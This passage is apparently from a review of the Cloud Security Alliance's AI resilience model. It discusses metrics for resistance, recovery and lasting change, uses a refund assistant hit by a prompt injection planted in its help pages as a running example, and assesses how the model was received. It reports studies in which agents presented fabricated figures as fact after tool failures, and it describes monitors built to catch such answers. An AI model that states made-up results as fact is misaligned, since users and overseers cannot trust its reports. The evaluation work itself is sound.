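The gap also lacks the required minimum in the CSA's definition of resistance. A model that falls from 99 to 85 percent has a larger gap than one that falls from 70 to 65, yet it remains much safer. Dividing the scores instead of subtracting them has the same drawback. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, lists such a ratio for tool failures and other faults, dividing accuracy with the fault by accuracy without it and capping the result at 1. The refund assistant that drops from 99 to 96 percent would score 0.97 whether its owner requires 95 percent or 98.

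To apply the CSA's definition, the retailer would have to run many attacks on its own assistant and count how often refund accuracy stays at or above 95 percent. It could take types of attack from the jailbreak benchmark, although MLCommons keeps the exact wording secret. The benchmark couldn't replace this test, because general safety benchmarks don't cover forbidden refunds.

### Measuring recovery

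Duan and colleagues provide the most useful data for the resilience pillar. They collected 1,259 records of agents using websites and desktop software, and identified 1,403 errors, such as typing a city into the wrong field. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers checked every mark. The recovery rate is

*R*/(*R* + *N*)

where *R* is the number of errors the agent recovered from without help and *N* is the number it did not. Agents recovered from 725 errors, or 52 percent. The rate was 54.8 percent on the desktop tasks and 32.8 percent on the web tasks, although different models did the two sets.

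Recovery was usually quick, with a median of two steps on the desktop tasks and three on the web tasks, though one recovery took 78 steps. These medians cover only the errors that agents recovered from. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6 percent of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9 percent, but their typical recovery speed was the same on shared tasks, so a score based on recovery time alone would not reflect the difference in how often they recovered.

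Recovering from only some errors may also be no better than recovering from none. Agents completed 60.0 percent of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18.0 percent of those in which they recovered from some, and 20.6 percent of those in which they recovered from none. A scale that gives 5 points for recovering from half the errors would therefore be misleading, at least for tasks like these.

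*Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (AlShikh, Ali and colleagues, 2025) gives another formula, "Multi-Step Task Resilience", which is the number of tasks in which an agent recovers by itself, divided by the number of multi-step tasks. This penalizes agents for avoiding mistakes. An agent that errs in 10 tasks out of 100 and recovers in 9 scores 9 percent, while one that errs in 60 and recovers in 30 scores 30 percent. The paper reports scores from 23.3 to 28.8 percent, but these come from simulated data whose averages AlShikh and colleagues chose in advance, so they are not evidence about real agents.

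Recovery also depends heavily on what went wrong. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), agents recovered from between 3.3 and 25.9 percent of malformed tool calls, depending on the model. They never recovered when a fault made the model repeat a single token (a fragment of text) until it reached its output limit, partly because the test environment ends a run when that happens. A company could restart the agent. In *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026), which tested ten systems on 400 household tasks, even successful runs differed in how much effort recovery took.

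None of these studies measures how long the retailer's staff and software together take to restore service after an attack, which is what the retailer most needs to know. Measuring that would require a drill in which someone plants an instruction in a test copy of the help pages and times the recovery.

### Failures that nobody notices

Recovery time has to be measured from when the failure begins, not from when someone reports it. Suppose an attacker plants the text at nine on Monday morning, the staff notice at noon on Thursday, and the repair takes six hours. The incident log shows a recovery time of six hours, but the assistant was below its minimum for 81 hours. If 168 hours scores 0, six hours scores 9.6 and 81 hours scores 5.2. In the worst case, the staff never notice, so the log shows no incident and the failure doesn't lower the score.

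Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that such "silent degradation" is the characteristic failure of AI systems. (The title refers to a gap in regulation, not to the MLCommons measure.) His example is a model that scores loan applications. When the lender starts serving a new group of customers, the model still scores every application on time, but less and less accurately. Monitoring that checks only whether the service responds will not detect the problem.

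Agents can fail this way within a single task. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents tasks involving files, databases and web services, and set up 2,100 runs in which a tool was supposed to fail. Depending on the agent, 19 to 68 percent of the runs ended in a correct answer, and 6 to 26 percent ended in a wrong answer that the agent stated as fact. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

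Agents gave false answers most often when data was incomplete, in 38.3 percent of those runs. When the system denied the agent permission to read a file, 15.3 percent of runs ended in a false answer, and the agent usually admitted that it had failed. A recovery rate alone would also hide how often agents give false answers. DeepSeek-V4 answered correctly in 67.6 percent of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 62.9 percent, but Haiku gave false answers more than three times as often.

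Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that combines a stronger model with code to compare an agent's answer with the data its tools returned. False answers fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent of runs, and correct ones rose from 45.6 to 56.3 percent. But $32,000 is the correct sum of the rows the agent received, so comparing it with those rows is unlikely to flag the error. Catching that mistake requires outside information, such as how many rows the table should have. Shelby recommends testing live systems with cases whose answers are known and deciding in advance how many errors count as a failure. The retailer could send its assistant 50 such refund requests every hour, which would limit how long a serious drop in accuracy could go unnoticed.

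### Measuring lasting change

For plasticity, the obvious method is to compare the system before and after a stressor:

Δ = *P*(after) − *P*(before)

Here *P* is performance on the same test both times. The retailer would need at least two tests. After retraining, its assistant might block 85 percent of planted instructions, up from 60, but grant only 93 percent of valid refunds, down from 99. A single plasticity score would have to combine the 25-point gain with the 6-point loss, and the paper leaves open whether a high score means improvement or only change.

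In *Modeling Resilience of Collaborative AI Systems*, Rimawi and Todescato (2024) tracked a robot arm's performance before, during and after a disruption. The robot learned to sort objects by colour from a person who stepped in whenever it was unsure. They measured performance as the share of the last five objects that the robot had sorted without help. Once it was working steadily, they switched off the lights above its camera. The share fell to zero, and then the robot learned to sort in the dimmer light. During this period, 59 readings were above the required minimum and 23 were below it, and the person helped with 44 of 82 objects.

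When the researchers switched the lights back on, performance collapsed again, and the robot had to relearn the original conditions. The adaptation that had helped it in the dark persisted and hurt its performance in the light, which a comparison made only in the dark would have missed. This was one run of one robot, but it suggests testing a system again after the stressor is gone.

One way to set the required minimum is to use the lowest reading from a system's steady period, as Rimawi and Todescato did in the robot experiment, where it was 0.40. This is easy to do, but it sets a lower minimum for an erratic system than for a reliable one.

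The agents studied by Duan and colleagues also seemed to learn from their errors. After recovering from one error, they recovered from 76.0 percent of later errors of the same type in the same task, compared with 47.5 percent of errors of other types. The difference may reflect existing skill rather than learning, since an agent that fixes one wrong-field error was probably already good at fixing them. The study also didn't test whether any benefit lasted beyond the task, as plasticity requires. AlShikh and colleagues propose an "Adaptability Delta", which is an agent's performance with a few examples minus its performance with none. It measures how much examples help, but it involves no stressor and no permanent change.

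The retailer also needs to save its test results and a copy of the assistant before the first attack. Otherwise, it may have nothing to compare the repaired version with.

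## How the model has been applied and received

The only known worked application of the model is the CSA's own. In her May 2025 article, Rempe uses the three pillars to explain four well-known failures of AI systems. All four are among the nine incidents in Part II of the original paper, where Spleiss describes them without assigning them to pillars. Rempe diagnoses each failure, lists the missing safeguards and draws a lesson, but does not give it a score.

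### Four failures sorted by pillar

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked like a teenager, on Twitter. Users flooded it with sexist and inflammatory comments, it started repeating them, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours. Rempe says Tay lacked resistance because it learned in real time from unfiltered messages. This fits the May 2024 definition, which covers misuse and abuse, although someone would still have to decide how many offensive tweets put a chatbot below its required minimum. The other two pillars also apply. Learning to insult people is a change for the worse, so it was dysfunctional plasticity if it lasted. Spleiss writes that Microsoft released Tay again and then shut it down over more inappropriate tweets, so the recovery also failed.

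Amazon built a tool to sort job applications and trained it on ten years of résumés. Because the company had mostly favoured men, the tool learned to rank women lower. Rempe says the project ended in 2018, but Spleiss writes that Amazon disbanded it in 2017. Rempe attributes the failure to poor plasticity, since the tool "could not evolve beyond its biased training data". But the tool was biased from the start, so it had no incident to grow from and no better state to return to. The discovery of the bias could be counted as the incident, but then the plasticity would belong to Amazon's engineers. Rempe recommends auditing the training data, adding synthetic examples of underrepresented groups and checking the model for fairness. These remedies fit resistance better than plasticity, because a developer would normally apply them before release. The bias was a resistance problem by Rempe's wording,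 in which resistance means avoiding failure, but not by the May 2024 wording, because nobody attacked or misused the tool.

Several people have died in crashes of Tesla cars running Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. Spleiss describes one from March 2019, in which Jeremy Banner switched on Autopilot and his car hit a semi-truck. Rempe assigns these crashes to the resilience pillar, because the system could not reliably tell when it was unable to handle the conditions and did not always hand control to the driver in time. This label fits better if the incident is the moment the car meets a situation it cannot handle, and recovery means that the driver takes over before the impact. If the incident is the fatal crash itself, there is no recovery to measure. On the first reading, the recovery time is a few seconds, and the system under test includes the driver. The crashes could also be assigned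 to the resistance pillar, because a driver who relies on Autopilot too much is arguably misusing it. Spleiss mentions critics who argue that Tesla's marketing misleads drivers about what Autopilot can do.

Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about refunds on bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot operated independently, but a tribunal ordered the airline to pay a partial refund and additional costs. Rempe calls this a failure of resistance and of oversight, which is not one of the model's pillars. The passenger had asked an honest question, so the case counts as a failure of resistance only under Rempe's wording. Under the May 2024 definition, it was an ordinary error that a performance test should catch.

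Tay is therefore the only clear match with the original definitions, and Tesla is a possible one. The mismatch starts in the original paper, where five of the nine incidents are about bias. These are Amazon's tool, an algorithm that misjudged the health risks of Black patients, risk assessments of criminal offenders, Google's Gemini, and the Apple Card, whose issuing bank a New York regulator later cleared of discriminating by sex. Tay is the only one of the nine in which people clearly pushed a system to misbehave. Spleiss cites these cases right after defining the pillars, but a system could resist every attack and recover within minutes while still treating women unfairly.

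An organization could close this gap by building fairness into the required minimum. The retailer, for example, could require 95 percent accuracy on refunds for each group of customers, not just on average. A tool like Amazon's would then fail before any resilience test began.

Rempe also chose systems that had already failed, so her labels cannot show whether a rating would have warned anyone. Testing this would require scoring a group of systems in advance and checking whether those with low scores later had more or worse incidents. An easier first step would be to ask several people to sort all nine incidents independently and see how often they agree. The Amazon and Tesla cases suggest they would often disagree.

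### Coverage, translations and citations

Trade coverage of the paper mostly repeated the Cloud Security Alliance's press release. SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance releases three papers offering guidance for AI implementation*, for instance, opens with the same text. Such coverage shows that editors thought the subject would interest their readers, but it contains no independent judgment of the model.

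The paper has also appeared in at least three other languages. A Japanese version of Spleiss came out in September 2024, and a Korean one, Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Resilience A Revolutionary Benchmarking Model for AI Safety* (2024), in December. Local chapters and volunteers produced both, outside the CSA's usual research process. CSA Greater China includes the Chinese version in a list of publications, *AI安全工作组* ("AI Security Working Group"), with a summary that says the paper gives standards for the resilience score. This overstates what the paper provides, since it leaves out the scoring procedure.

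The same Chinese list includes a testing standard that is much closer to a usable benchmark. It sorts attacks on language models into four classes, from random attempts to "white-box" attacks by someone with full knowledge of the model. Its two main metrics are the attack success rate and the decline rate. The standard calls its subject "resilience", though it measures what the CSA's model calls resistance.

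Searches by title, author and pillar names found no academic citation of the paper, no independent review, no published score for any AI system and no use by a regulator. Without published scores, outsiders have no results to check. These findings do not show that anyone considered the model and rejected it, because a general search could miss a mention in a regulator's document, companies seldom publish their internal risk assessments, and academics rarely review industry white papers.

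### Similar schemes by other authors

In *Artificial Intelligence Resilience*, a review in a Chinese engineering journal, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) divide AI resilience in much the same way as the CSA, but into four parts. Robustness is steady performance despite noise and changing conditions, and defensibility is the ability to detect and block attacks. Together these correspond to the CSA's resistance pillar, while recoverability and evolvability roughly match the other two. Splitting resistance in two solves a problem with Spleiss's definition, because a supplier's faulty price list now falls under robustness. The review does not cite the CSA's paper.

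The review's findings support Spleiss's complaint that existing benchmarks neglect resilience. Li and colleagues found that researchers had concentrated on robustness during training and defence after deployment, and had paid much less attention to recovery or to how systems might emerge stronger from failure. Most evaluations relied on laboratory measures such as accuracy and attack success rates, and few recreated realistic breakdowns. Li and colleagues also call for evaluators to report overheads, including recovery delays and the extra computing that robust training needs, which can be more than ten times that of ordinary training. The CSA's score does not account for cost, so a company could raise its rating with safeguards too expensive to be worth having.

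Sun and colleagues drew on ecology and immunology to arrive at their own pair of properties, resistance and resilience. When several groups independently arrive at similar divisions, that is some evidence that the divisions are useful, but the evidence is weaker here because engineers already had similar lists. Leach notes that resilience programmes typically aim to anticipate, withstand, recover and adapt, and NIST has built a framework for cyber-resiliency around these four abilities. The last three correspond closely to the CSA's pillars.

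A score that is also called "AI resilience" shows what a complete formula might look like, although it rates something else. *AI Exposure and AI Resilience* (2026) assesses how well software businesses can cope with competition from AI. Its score is

*R* = min(*P*, *A*) + *B* − *M*

where *P* is the strength of the business's protective position and *A* is its adaptability. *B* is 1 if the business rates at least 4 for both technical maturity and ability to carry out projects, and 0 otherwise. *M* is 1 if its economic viability is 2 or lower, and 0 otherwise. The result can't go below 1 or above 5. A business with a protective position of 5 and an adaptability of 2 therefore starts from 2, because the formula does not let a strength make up for a weakness.

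If the CSA's model used the lowest pillar score as the overall rating, the systems rated 16:5-8-3 and 16:0-8-8 would get 3 and 0 instead of 16. Improving any pillar except the weakest would then not raise the rating. The minimum still seems the better choice for a buyer who can't tolerate a serious weakness in any pillar.

The popularity of the phrase "AI resilience" is weak evidence that the CSA's model is popular, because the phrase has spread in a sense that has little to do with rating AI systems. Bengio and colleagues apply it to society's efforts to cope with AI, which they call uneven and largely untested. Zaremba, in *AI 时代的韧性* ("Resilience in the Age of AI"), uses it for a programme in which the OpenAI Foundation is finalizing more than $130 million in grants. He compares AI to fire, which became safer as societies developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, professional fire brigades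 and building codes.

### The CSA's later work

In November 2024 the working group behind the model published guidance on auditing AI, *AI Risk Management: Thinking Beyond Regulatory Boundaries*. According to THE Journal's *Cloud Security Alliance Report Offers Framework for Trustworthy AI* (2024), the group argues that audits should go beyond legal compliance and prioritize resilience, transparency and ethical accountability. Resilience remained a priority for the group, but in this guidance it is one aim of an audit rather than a three-part rating. Auditors following this advice would need a way to measure resilience, which the score could not yet provide.

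The CSA's main reference for AI security is now its AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of safeguards. Leach describes it as an auditable foundation that covers continuity, model security, data governance, identity and supply-chain risk, and mentions neither the pillars nor the score. A catalogue is easier to audit than a resilience score, because an auditor can check without staging an attack whether the retailer keeps a clean copy of its help pages. But this check does not show whether the staff can restore the copy in six hours. The CSA's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026), which follows the matrix, assesses how well developed an organization's security programme is, in areas such as incident response and application security. Both are about the organization, whereas Spleiss wanted to rate the AI system.

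The CSA has come closest to the public rating she proposed with RiskRubric.ai, a free leaderboard it launched with the security company Noma Security and two other partners. According to Digital IT News' *RiskRubric.ai Introduces AI Model Risk Leaderboard*, the site rates hundreds of language models on transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. Reliability and security overlap with resistance, but none of the six categories covers recovery or lasting change, probably because the site rates models and not deployments. Still, the CSA had a chance to use its three pillars in a working product and used other categories instead.

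By August 2026 the model was also missing from the CSA's list of its main AI work. *CSAI Foundation*, the CSA's page for a nonprofit it set up for AI security and safety, lists the controls matrix, a credential for professionals, a certification for organizations, an AI auditor and RiskRubric.ai.

That month the foundation opened the AI Resilience Center of Excellence. Neither the Cloud Security Alliance's press release nor the Center's own page, CSAI Foundation's *AI Resilience Center of Excellence*, mentions the model, although the Center's name suggests a continuation of the 2024 paper. Both describe the aim as helping organizations to "protect, monitor, contain, and recover". Protecting is close to the model's resistance pillar, and recovering to its resilience pillar. Monitoring and containing have no matching pillar, though they matter a great deal when an AI agent fails without anyone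 noticing. The plasticity pillar matches none of the four verbs, although a sponsor quoted in the press release says that organizations must also learn from what happened.

The Center considers a wider range of problems than Spleiss did. On its page, it warns not only of attacks but also of systems that "fail on their own", for example because of excessive permissions or a rushed deployment. It counts prompt injection, the kind of attack the retailer suffered, among these failures, which is odd because someone usually plants the injected text on purpose.

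The Center calls itself vendor-neutral, but its founding partner is Rubrik, which sells data protection and recovery products, including one for undoing AI agents' mistakes. Rubrik also contributed to Leach's July 2026 article, which cites Rubrik's finding that 88 percent of security leaders want a way to roll back an agent's actions. Emphasizing recovery is sensible, but Rubrik has a commercial interest in that emphasis.

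Leach's article is the best guide to what the CSA might eventually measure. He recommends that managers report six things to their boards, most of which a company could start recording now.

| Measure | Closest part of the 2024 model |
|---|---|
| Time to detect a change in behaviour | The resilience pillar, if recovery time includes detection |
| Time to contain an agent's actions | The resilience pillar, in part |
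| Time to restore validated output | The resilience pillar |
| Share of critical agents with a tested fallback and a way to stop them | The "capacity and capability" in the resilience pillar |
| Share of AI systems in the company's inventory | None |
| Concentration on particular models, clouds and data sources | Diversity |

The first measure would have shown the retailer's long delay in noticing the planted text. Leach also sets a stricter test for recovery than Spleiss does, because he does not count a system as recovered until someone has validated its behaviour. But none of his six measures covers how many attacks a system withstands or whether it is better or worse afterward, so a company could do well on all of them and still suffer the same attack every month.

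The Center has promised its own metrics, maturity models, a reference architecture for AI agents whose failures companies can recover from, and kits for practicing responses to problems such as corrupted data or a runaway agent. On its page, the Center describes this as "a launch, not a finished catalog". As of early December 2026, four months after the launch, none of these publications had been found.
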